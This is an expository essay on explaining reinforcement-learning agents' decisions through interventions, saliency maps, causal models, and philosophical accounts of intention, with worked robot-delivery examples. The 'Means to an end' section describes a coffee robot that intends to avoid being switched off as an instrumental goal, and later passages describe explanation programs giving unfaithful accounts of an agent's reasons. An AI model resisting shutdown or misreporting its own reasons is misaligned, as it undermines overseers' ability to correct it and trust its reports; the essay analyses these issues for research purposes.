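In the first experiment, an agent has to reach a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze whose floor is either grass or sand. Déletang and colleagues trained a *narrow* agent only in mazes where the pill was always on one side when the floor was grass and on the other when it was sand. They trained a *broad* agent on all four combinations of floor and side. Both agents almost always reach the pill in mazes like those the narrow agent trained in.

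| Probability that the agent goes... | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left, whatever the floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| to the side that usually goes with grass, when the analyst lays grass, wherever the pill is | 0.996 | 0.515 |

The first row shows an association, and the other two show the results of interventions. When the analyst places the pill without regard to the floor, the pill's position matches the floor only half the time. The narrow agent finds the pill in nearly all the matching mazes and in few of the others, so it succeeds about half the time overall. The explanation "It turned left because the pill was on the left" is therefore faithful for the broad agent and false for the narrow one, although it fits both agents' original runs equally well.

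Adjusting for the floor would not have helped, because the original runs contain no maze in which the floor and the pill disagree.

A second experiment tests whether an agent remembers. The floor at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. Two agents turn correctly in at least about 98% of runs. One has an internal memory. The other has none, so it walks along the wall on the side where it must turn and uses its position to keep track of the direction. Near the end of the corridor, the analysts push each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still turns correctly with probability 0.996. For the agent without one, that probability drops to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

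In another test, a reward sits behind a door, and the agent needs a key if the door is closed. Two agents both collect the reward nearly every time. The first picks up the key with probability 0.998 when the analysts close the door and 0.513 when they open it. The second picks it up almost always, whether the door is closed (0.998) or open (0.996). If the door is closed and somebody asks why the agent fetched the key, "because the door was closed" is at least partly right for the first agent, but the second would have fetched the key anyway.

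Interventions can also show where a policy stops working. An agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room collected 96.5% of them when tested with rewards in the same area. When the analysts moved the reward, its success rate fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An agent that explained its competence by its average score would not reveal these differences.

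In the *mimic* experiment, a red and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment, and one copies the other. If the analysts only watch, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5, however the agents move. It rises to 0.823 if the analysts force red to go left and blue goes right.

### A counterfactual about an agent nobody can rerun

Sometimes an analyst has a single recorded run and no access to the agent. In a further experiment, two identical rooms each contain a red and a green pill, and one of two gates opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the open gate and takes the red pill. The analyst wants to know which pill the agent would have taken if the other gate had opened.

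Déletang and colleagues assume that the agent comes from a population with two equally common types, one that likes red pills and one that likes green. They train an agent of each type to see how that type behaves. Seeing the unknown agent take a red pill raises the probability that it is the red type from 0.5 to 0.996. If each type takes its own colour with probability 0.996, the chance that the agent would take a red pill behind the other gate is 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004, or 0.992, as they report.

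The answer depends mostly on the assumed population. Suppose the population contained two more types, equally common, that take red in one room and green in the other. The recorded run would fit one of these as well as it fits the red type, and the answer would fall to about one half. Déletang and colleagues accept that an analyst cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims about such an agent without a suitable reference group.

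Déletang and colleagues demonstrate their approach in tiny worlds, and for most of the experiments they had trained the agents to differ in exactly the way the test was meant to detect. The results show that the right intervention exposes such differences, but not that an analyst would think of that intervention for an unfamiliar agent. The paper calls finding it the main challenge. It gives no confidence intervals and leaves open how to automate the work.

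### Saliency maps as a source of guesses

For agents that take images as input, researchers often get their hypotheses from a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choice. One method blurs a small patch, measures how much the network's preferences among actions change, and repeats this across the image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps and 5 on finding altered situations in which the agent would act differently.

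Blurring is itself an intervention, but on pixels. It can show that the choice depends on a patch of floor, but not whether the network detects a floor, an edge or a colour there. The game also never produces blurred patches, so the network's response to one may reveal little about normal play.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed the claims researchers had based on saliency maps. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own by changing the game's state instead of the pixels and measuring whether the maps changed as each claim implied.

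In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A well-known claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this claim by shifting the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right.

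The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's results got worse by differing amounts, while the score's brightness stayed much the same. The score evidently influenced play, but the map did not show how. Enemies also seemed to become brighter as they came closer, but the researchers found almost no relation between brightness and distance, either in normal play or after they moved the enemies.

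Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are tools for exploring, not explaining. They studied three cases in two games, using agents trained by a single method. These cases are enough to show that a saliency map cannot establish a claim about an agent, but they don't measure how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong.

A later example comes from Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The enemy's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching that paddle and ignoring the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents do learn this shortcut. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, and *HackAtari* (2024) points out that this leads observers to think that the agent has understood the game. HackAtari provides 50 variations on 16 Atari environments for testing such beliefs. *Deep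 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) argues that altering the game is the only way to expose the shortcut explicitly. The Pong agent learned a shortcut that nobody had planted, unlike the one learned by the narrow agent in the grass-and-sand maze.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask and reports that its saliency maps are more faithful than those of five earlier methods across six environments. In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) use a saliency map to choose which pixels to alter when generating an image that would change the agent's action. That image, rather than the map, serves as the explanation.

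Faithfulness scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true mechanism inside a deep network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, therefore rebuilt the Atari console in a form that many explanation methods can analyse. Their version reproduces 64 games exactly, so a researcher can check whether a method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick or to a line of the game's program. So far they have shown only that such checks are feasible. The checks also test explanations of the console rather than of the agent playing it, so a method could pass them and still misdescribe a learned policy.

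### Letting a program search for causes

Some newer methods search for causes without needing an analyst to guess them first. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) intervene by adding a small random shift to every action the agent takes, and record the total reward. A program then condenses each episode into a single number Z, calculated from the states and actions at each moment, and fits a simple model in which the reward is proportional to Z, plus noise. It adjusts the calculation until shifting the actions changes Z and the reward as the model predicts. An engineer can then see which variables, at which moments, contribute most to Z.

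The method showed that a policy for swinging a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, it showed that swinging the arm forward too early led to low rewards, and that the robot had trouble with balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table. Kekić and colleagues compared the finding about difficult balls with 400 balls that the robot had missed, and the misses fitted the pattern.

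These explanations address why a policy succeeds or fails. Kekić and colleagues change only the actions, so their method does not show which observations led the agent to swing early. They prove that the summary is unique under certain conditions, including that an exact summary exists, but real tasks may not meet these conditions.

*Counterfactual states* come closer to explaining a single choice. A counterfactual state is similar to the actual one, but the policy would have acted differently in it. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of finding such states for an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. Each method succeeded in 99 of 100 cases. One uses a network to generate states. After more than half a day of training, the network takes less than a millisecond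 per case, but 18% of its states are impossible, such as a station with more bicycles than it can hold. The other three methods search only states that the agent could reach, and take between 35 and 191 seconds per case.

Even the method that changed the fewest features altered 12 of the 38 that describe the scheme, or about 31%. The agent would have acted differently with all 12 changes, but to find out which changes mattered, an analyst would still have to make them one at a time or in small groups.

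Researchers can also intervene inside the network, which Déletang and colleagues mention but do not try. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes such experiments on robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The researchers switched off one feature at a time while the robot worked, and compared the effect on its success rate with the effect of switching off a random feature. In a policy called OpenVLA, three of the features they had linked to particular events accounted for nearly all of the drop in success rate. This establishes that the features matter to the robot's success, but what each one represents is a separate hypothesis, as with a bright patch on a saliency map.

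### Explaining an action by what it leads to

An analyst who has a causal model still has to use it to answer "why?" *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) does this for *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict the results of their actions. The paper adds an *action influence model*, a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action.

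The main example is a version of the strategy game StarCraft II reduced to four actions and nine variables. An engineer draws arrows by hand to show which variables affect which others. For instance, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only through the action "train soldiers". While the agent learns to play, a second program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation to each arrow.

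To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring rewards, and reports only the first and last links. Its answer is that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. To answer "why not barracks?", the program uses the equations to simulate conditions in which building barracks would be the best choice, and reports how they differ from the actual conditions. In the example, the agent has one supply depot, but would have three in the conditions that favour barracks.

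Madumal and colleagues checked how well the models predicted the agent's next action in six tasks. With the best of three ways of fitting the equations, accuracy ranged from 57% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method doesn't handle well, to 95% for StarCraft. They also tested the StarCraft explanations on 120 people.

An action influence model can predict an agent's actions well and still explain them unfaithfully, because the arrows in its causal graph describe the game, not the network that chose the action. In the original T-shaped mazes, such a model could predict the narrow agent's choices almost perfectly, but its explanation, "it turned left to reach the pill", would still be wrong.

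The engineer's arrows may also be wrong or incomplete. Madumal and colleagues call the need for a ready-made causal graph a weakness, and Kekić and colleagues cite it as one way their own method differs. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an experiment that learns a structural causal model alongside the policy in two simple control tasks. Its explanations varied 82% less than random ones, but even a method that was consistently wrong would beat random explanations on that measure.

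### Building the explanation into the decision

An alternative is to design the agent so that it bases its decisions only on quantities that people can read. *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) does this for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a building it has not fully explored. The robot chooses among openings that lead into unexplored space. For each opening, a neural network uses a camera image to estimate the probability that the opening leads to the goal, the remaining distance if it does, and the distance wasted if it does not. An ordinary formula then combines these estimates with the distance to each opening, and the robot heads for the one with the shortest expected travel distance.

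Suppose the delivery robot is in an unfamiliar building and can see two openings. The left one is 11 metres away and the right one 5 metres. With either, the robot has 20 metres left to travel if the opening leads to the goal, and 80 metres if it is a dead end and the robot has to turn back and go another way. If the network gives the left opening a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.5, the expected distances are:

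- left: 11 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 49 metres
- right: 5 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 55 metres

If the robot goes left and somebody asks "why not right?", it can answer that it would have gone right if it had estimated the chance of success on the left at below 0.6, because the expected distance on the left would then be more than 55 metres. Stein's program finds such answers by adjusting the network in small steps until the expected distance through the other opening is shorter. It then reports how the most important estimates, usually four, changed.

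The same adjustment can correct the robot. If a supervisor agrees that the left opening was a poor choice, she can keep the adjusted network, and the robot turns right. An action influence model cannot be used this way, because editing its equations would not change the agent's behaviour.

Stein also trains the robot by this procedure. At each step, a program that knows the whole map names the best opening, and the procedure adjusts the network by one small step towards an explanation of why the robot should have chosen it. In 1,000 trials on floor plans of university buildings, robots trained this way travelled 9.1% less than a planner without learning, which treats all unexplored space as empty. A robot that learned the same estimates without the explanation step travelled 5.1% less than that planner. Readable intermediate quantities therefore did not worsen navigation, at least compared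 with these two alternatives.

To test the corrections, Stein took the 50 trials in which the trained robot had done worst compared with the planner without learning. He applied one correction in each, at the start of the longest stretch of bad choices. With four estimates per explanation, 37 of the 50 corrections succeeded, and the average distance fell from 124 to 94. With all the estimates, 43 succeeded and the average fell to 93. The planner without learning averaged 85 on these trials, so the corrections closed most of the gap.

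Stein puts the total saving after corrections at 12.7%. He appears to have added 3.6% to the earlier 9.1%, but the two percentages have different bases, and his averages imply a saving closer to 12.3%. The program with the full map also decided when to intervene and which opening the robot should have preferred. The experiment therefore shows that editing the explanation changes the action, but it doesn't show that a person could tell when to edit it.

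A number that controls the decision may also represent something other than what its label suggests. Stein trains the network to produce good choices, and it may learn to overestimate the probability of an opening because doing so leads to better routes. The explanation "I thought the left had a 70% chance" would then describe the calculation accurately but give a misleading estimate of the chance of an opening.

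The robot also can't explain how it gets its estimates from the image. In one of Stein's test environments, a green path on the floor marks the only route to the goal. The robot can report that it considered an opening promising, but not whether the green path was the reason. To find out, an engineer has to repaint the floor in the simulator and see whether the estimate changes.

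## Telling intended effects from side effects

Repainting the floor can show what a robot responds to, but not which results it intended. Suppose the corridor runs past a hospital ward, where the delivery robot's motor wakes the patients. Every off-peak trip through the corridor delivers a parcel, arrives on average 12 seconds sooner than a trip by lift, wakes patients and wears down the wheels. If a nurse asks what the robot was trying to do, a list of all these effects would be true but would not tell her which ones the robot intended.

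Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls distinguishing intended effects from side effects the "fundamental problem" of *teleological inference*, which means working out what an action was for. Someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets coffee, loses the coin, and uses water and electricity. These effects always occur together, so even a perfect causal model of the machine does not show which of them the customer wanted.

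### Whether reasons are causes

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's reason for acting. *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many were convinced in the early 1960s that reasons could not be causes. One argument was that causal claims rest on general laws and repeated observation, whereas we usually know why someone acted without either. Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" largely ended that consensus. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, which reprints the essay, Davidson (2001) accepts that explaining an action by its reasons does not require laws, but maintains that the reasons can still be among its causes.

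For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. The robot favours short trips and believes that the corridor is short. This definition excludes effects the agent did not know about. In an example from the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a man turns on a light without knowing that it will alert a burglar. Davidson also requires that the reason produced the action. A robot barred from the lift may favour short trips, but that is not why it takes the corridor.

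A reason can also cause an action without making it intentional. In one of Davidson's examples, a climber realises that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His reason causes the fall, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson eventually gave up hope of stating sufficient conditions for intentional action. He also came to think that intending to do something later, which the 1963 essay had neglected, was the more basic notion.

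In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "why?" applies to it, one that asks for the agent's purpose or grounds. The same action can be described in many ways, and the agent may know it under some descriptions and not others. She also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009), she denied that an intention causes the action that carries it out.

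*Intention* (Thompson, 1998), an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book of the same name, describes her comparison of two shopping lists. A shopper carries one list, and a detective who follows him writes the other, recording what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the shopper changes what is in the basket.

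Each view sets a requirement for an agent that explains itself. On Davidson's view, the stated reason must have helped produce the action, which an engineer can investigate by changing the reason and seeing whether the action changes. On Anscombe's view, the statement must come from whatever guides the action, as the list guides the shopper. Like the detective, a speech program that guesses a purpose from the robot's logs does not meet this second requirement, even if it guesses well. An engineer can try to meet both requirements without deciding whether intentions are causes.

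### Preventing an effect

Compagno proposes identifying which effect an agent intends through *interference*, preventing one effect and seeing whether the action continues. If athletes who are barred from competitions train just as much as before, they were not training to win medals. An ordinary causal experiment would stop people training and count their medals, which would show that training leads to medals but not that anyone trains to win them.

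Compagno builds on Anscombe and agrees that intentions are not causes. But medals that nobody has won yet cannot affect today's training. The ban changes the training because the athletes know about it and no longer expect medals. Likewise, if an engineer installs soundproof doors on the ward and the robot still takes the corridor, that is evidence that it was not trying to wake the patients, but only if the robot's model includes the new doors.

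Some effects are also hard to prevent separately. Compagno suggests making athletes smoke to test whether they train in order to live longer, but smoking would probably make them less fit too. Preventing an effect can also fail to show that it was one of the agent's reasons if the agent has another sufficient reason. Someone who trains for both fitness and medals, and would train for either alone, will keep training even if they can no longer win medals.

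### Guaranteeing the effect instead

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite test. In its first version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect.

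The same test shows that the delivery robot, which cares only about time, intends to arrive earlier but does not intend to wake the patients. At an off-peak hour, it expects the trip to take 5.8 minutes by corridor and 6 by lift. If the lift were guaranteed to take 5.8 minutes too, the robot would find it just as good. If instead a lift trip were guaranteed to wake the patients too, it would still take 6 minutes, and the robot would still prefer the corridor.

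The first version of the test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Giving also signs her up for a newsletter, which is a side effect. Suppose each of her three reasons is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she were guaranteed any one of the three benefits without giving, keeping the money would be worth 4 and giving would still be worth 7. She would still give, so the test would wrongly classify all three benefits as unintended.

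Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee several outcomes at once in the test, and look for a set that is just large enough. Without the gift, any two of the benefits are worth 8, which is more than 7, but one is not enough. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The newsletter never makes a difference, so it belongs to no such set and she does not intend it. This version also shows that the athlete who trains for fitness and medals intends both.

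An action may by chance lead to different outcomes in different circumstances, and the agent may intend only some of them. A robotic surgeon that operates on a patient with a poor chance of survival intends to save him, even if he dies. A spy may send signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

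The final version of the test therefore guarantees outcomes only in chosen circumstances, and again looks for the smallest sufficient set. Let U(π) be the expected value of the policy the agent follows, and let π̂ be an alternative policy. The outcomes in a set Y, in circumstances W, are intended if

U(π) ≤ U(π̂, with Y guaranteed in W),

and no smaller choice of Y or W would be enough. To guarantee an outcome here means to fix it at the value it would have had under π.

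This test shows whether the robot intended to arrive late today, when a blockage turned a 4-minute trip into a 10-minute one. If we guarantee that the robot would also arrive in 4 minutes by lift whenever the corridor is clear, the lift averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 minutes, compared with 5.8 for the corridor. The robot then has a reason to switch to the lift, so it intends the 4-minute arrival when the corridor is clear. If we instead guarantee only that the lift would take 10 minutes whenever the corridor is blocked, the lift averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 minutes, and the robot has no reason to switch. Today's 10-minute trip therefore resulted from the robot's choice, but the robot did not intend it to take that long.

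The calculation uses the agent's model of the world, even where that model is wrong. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead, but in his model the pedestrian is somebody else, so the killing is not intentional.

### Means to an end

A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the robot intends each step, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen anyway. It intends to stay switched on because it cannot otherwise deliver the coffee, not because it values staying on for its own sake. AI safety researchers call such aims *instrumental goals*.

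In earlier work, Everitt and others gave a criterion for diagrams of causes: an outcome can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to something the agent values. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path. In the robot's diagram, the route leads to noise and the noise wakes patients, but no arrow leads from waking patients to anything the robot values. An engineer can therefore rule out an intention to wake patients without calculating any numbers.

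A path shows only that an intention is possible. If the engineer makes the robot count waking patients as a 0.1-minute delay, the corridor counts as 5.9 minutes and the robot still takes it. Patients' sleep now matters to the robot, but it does not intend to wake them, because guaranteeing that the lift would wake them too would only make the lift worse. If the penalty is 0.5 minutes, the corridor counts as 6.3 minutes and the robot takes the lift. It does so in order to let patients sleep, because it would go back to the corridor if they were guaranteed to sleep through a corridor trip.

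### The definition this test repairs

Ward and colleagues developed their test from a definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Under that definition, an agent intends to affect the variables that would have to be fixed before some other action became at least as good as the one it chose. The value it intends to bring about is the best one it considers possible.

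Ward and colleagues object to the second step. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and is rewarded when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible result for the algorithm, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the watching that happens while the user sleeps, but not the watching it causes by choosing videos. Their new test reverses both results. Ward and colleagues prove that, under this test, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model.

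Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that it sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars. They suggest "hopes" instead, and add that it may make sense to include all reasonably good outcomes.

Both definitions compare the agent's choice with a *reference set* of alternatives, so which effects count as intended can depend on what is in the set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. The reference set thus has the same role as the foil in a contrastive explanation.

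A harder problem is that the result depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent counts as intending his death.

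A robot could avoid blame in the same way because of how its model is built. Suppose the robot sounds a horn so that people in the corridor will step aside, and the horn wakes patients. Waking the patients is a side effect if the model has separate variables for the people and the patients, but it is part of what the robot intends if the model has a single variable for "everyone nearby notices the horn". Whether "I did not mean to wake anyone" is true may therefore depend on which variables an engineer chose.

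Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can also imply that an agent intends a means but not the end it serves. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and she values both. If somebody guaranteed the grades, she would still get the job, so she would stop studying. Grades alone are therefore a smallest sufficient set, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades themselves. Ward and colleagues' test also requires a smallest set, so it gives the same answer for the model without this variable.

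### Foreseen but not intended

People may hold an agent responsible for an effect it did not intend. In law, *oblique* or indirect intent covers the almost certain side effects of what somebody set out to do. A man who puts a bomb on a plane to claim insurance on the aircraft may not want the passengers to die, but he knows they will. Ward and colleagues' test covers only direct intent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) is an attempt to broaden Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover oblique intent as well.

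Ordinary language doesn't clearly separate intended effects from side effects either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them.

If the robot tells the nurse only that it did not intend to wake the patients, she may conclude that it did not know it would wake them. A better answer would give the purpose and the foreseen effect separately: "I took the corridor to arrive sooner. I expected to wake some patients." To say the second sentence, the robot must be able to predict side effects, which the test for intention does not do.

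### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Observers often can't read an agent's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however someone changes its environment, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

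Ward and colleagues first apply their definition of intention to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers later put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its course, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. The full definition requires checking every combination of outcomes, which they could not do because there are too many.

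They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. When the user's first message already mentioned a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice, but it kept hinting when the message mentioned an apple instead. The apple message was a control, showing that naming just any fruit was not enough to change the model's behaviour. In a variant, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user first towards "monkey" and then towards "banana", as one would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

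In another test, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

A final example shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. One could test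 whether the name is enough to explain the refusal by having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it.

These are single conversations, and GPT-4's responses were not counted, so they illustrate the method but do not measure the model's intentions. A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change how a language model interprets the situation. Ward and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 is roughly the kind of agent their theorem describes because it adapts to many tasks, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true.

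### Agents that store their goals

*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents keep an explicit record of their beliefs, desires and adopted plans. A program can therefore explain an agent's action by looking up the goal behind it instead of inferring that goal from experiments.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for this. It uses a *goal-plan tree*, in which goals branch into smaller goals and finally into actions. A goal may require all the branches directly below it or only one. An explanation can contain desires, beliefs and *valuings*, which are preferences between options.

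1. Start from the action and go up the tree, collecting the goals it serves. Leave out any goal that only offers a choice, because the option chosen is more informative.
2. Collect the conditions that made the action and those goals possible.
3. At each choice along the way, collect the conditions that ruled out other options. If another option was available, add that the agent preferred the one it took.
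4. If the question names a foil, find the lowest point in the tree from which both the action and the foil could have followed. Keep the choice made at that point and drop the goals and conditions above it. Also drop the conditions for earlier actions, since someone who found those surprising would have asked about them.

In Winikoff's example, a software agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

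- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts of the explanation remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The agent chooses between the cards after choosing the kitchen, so the explanation no longer includes anything about Ann or the shop.

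Some foils do not shorten the answer. If somebody asks "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six parts, including Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to a comparison with the shop. When the question names no foil, the algorithm combines the answers for every possible foil, which here also gives all six parts.

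In Winikoff's computer tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers were still much shorter on average than full explanations. They stayed roughly the same length once the full explanations had more than about ten parts.

Such an explanation is faithful to the agent's goals as long as the tree controls what the agent does. Ward and colleagues point out that frameworks of this kind usually take intention as given and do not combine easily with statistical learning, so they help little with neural networks. They also leave out side effects. A delivery robot with a goal-plan tree could tell the nurse that waking patients was not among its goals, but the tree would not show whether the robot had expected to wake them. The explanation "I preferred the corridor to the lift" also omits the 12 seconds, unless the designer has recorded what makes each option valuable.

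### Habits, ties and mistaken self-models

Suppose the robot compared the two routes only once, in January, and has taken the corridor ever since. Guaranteeing a quick arrival by lift would not change its route, so the behavioural test detects no intention to arrive sooner. The version that uses the robot's beliefs and values detects one, because it assumes that the robot's choice still depends on them. The behavioural result is more accurate for today's trip. A faithful answer would be "I always take the corridor. I settled on it in January because it was faster."

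Winikoff's algorithm can represent some habits. A designer can mark a choice as ordered, so that the agent takes the first option whose conditions hold. If the corridor comes first, the robot explains only that the corridor was open, without mentioning preferences. This is accurate but leaves out that the designer put the corridor first. Anscombe allowed for a similar answer from people, who sometimes do things intentionally for no particular reason.

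The two methods can give different results when options are equally good. If both routes took equally long on average, Ward and colleagues' test would correctly find no outcome for the sake of which the robot chose the corridor over the lift, because the lift would be just as good without any outcome being guaranteed. Winikoff's algorithm could report a preference for the corridor when the robot had none, because it is based on the assumption that an agent prefers the option it took to any other that was available.

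The behavioural test can also create a tie. If somebody guarantees a 5.8-minute trip by lift, the robot has no reason to switch and may keep using the corridor, so an observer would miss its intention. An engineer can break the tie by adding one second to every corridor trip during the test. This delay is much smaller than the corridor's 12-second advantage, so the robot will switch only if the guarantee has removed that advantage.

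A mistaken self-model is harder to detect. Suppose the programmers have barred the robot from the lift, but the program that writes its explanations still uses the decision rule from before the ban. The program applies Ward and colleagues' test to that rule and finds that the robot took the corridor to arrive sooner. The calculation and the travel times are correct, but the robot would have taken the corridor even if the lift had been faster. A BDI agent would make the same kind of mistake if it explained its actions using an outdated goal-plan tree.

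Running the test on the explanation program again would repeat the error. An engineer has to run it on the program that steers the robot, with a quick arrival guaranteed, and see that the robot still avoids the lift.

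## Stating what the agent will do next and when it would change course

An explanation program with an outdated copy of the robot's decision rule will also be wrong about the robot's next trip. Suppose a recipient asks how her three o'clock parcel will reach her, and the answer is "by the corridor". That answer could be a forecast or a report of a decision. A colleague who has watched the robot for a month could give the same forecast, and might be right more often than the explanation program.

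### Predicting an action and deciding on it

The sentence "I will take the corridor" can express a belief about the future or an intention. Philosophers who hold that intending involves believing point to this shared form. But the two differ in what follows if the robot takes the lift instead. A colleague who predicted that the robot would take the corridor has to correct her forecast. If the robot had decided on the corridor, either it changed its mind or something went wrong with the action.

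Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs. He writes that people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance on what they will do. Bratman (1987) develops this into a theory in which intentions are parts of partial plans and inputs to further reasoning. Once the robot has settled on the corridor for three o'clock, it can work out when to charge its battery and turn down a job that would need it in the lift at that time, without comparing the routes again for each decision.

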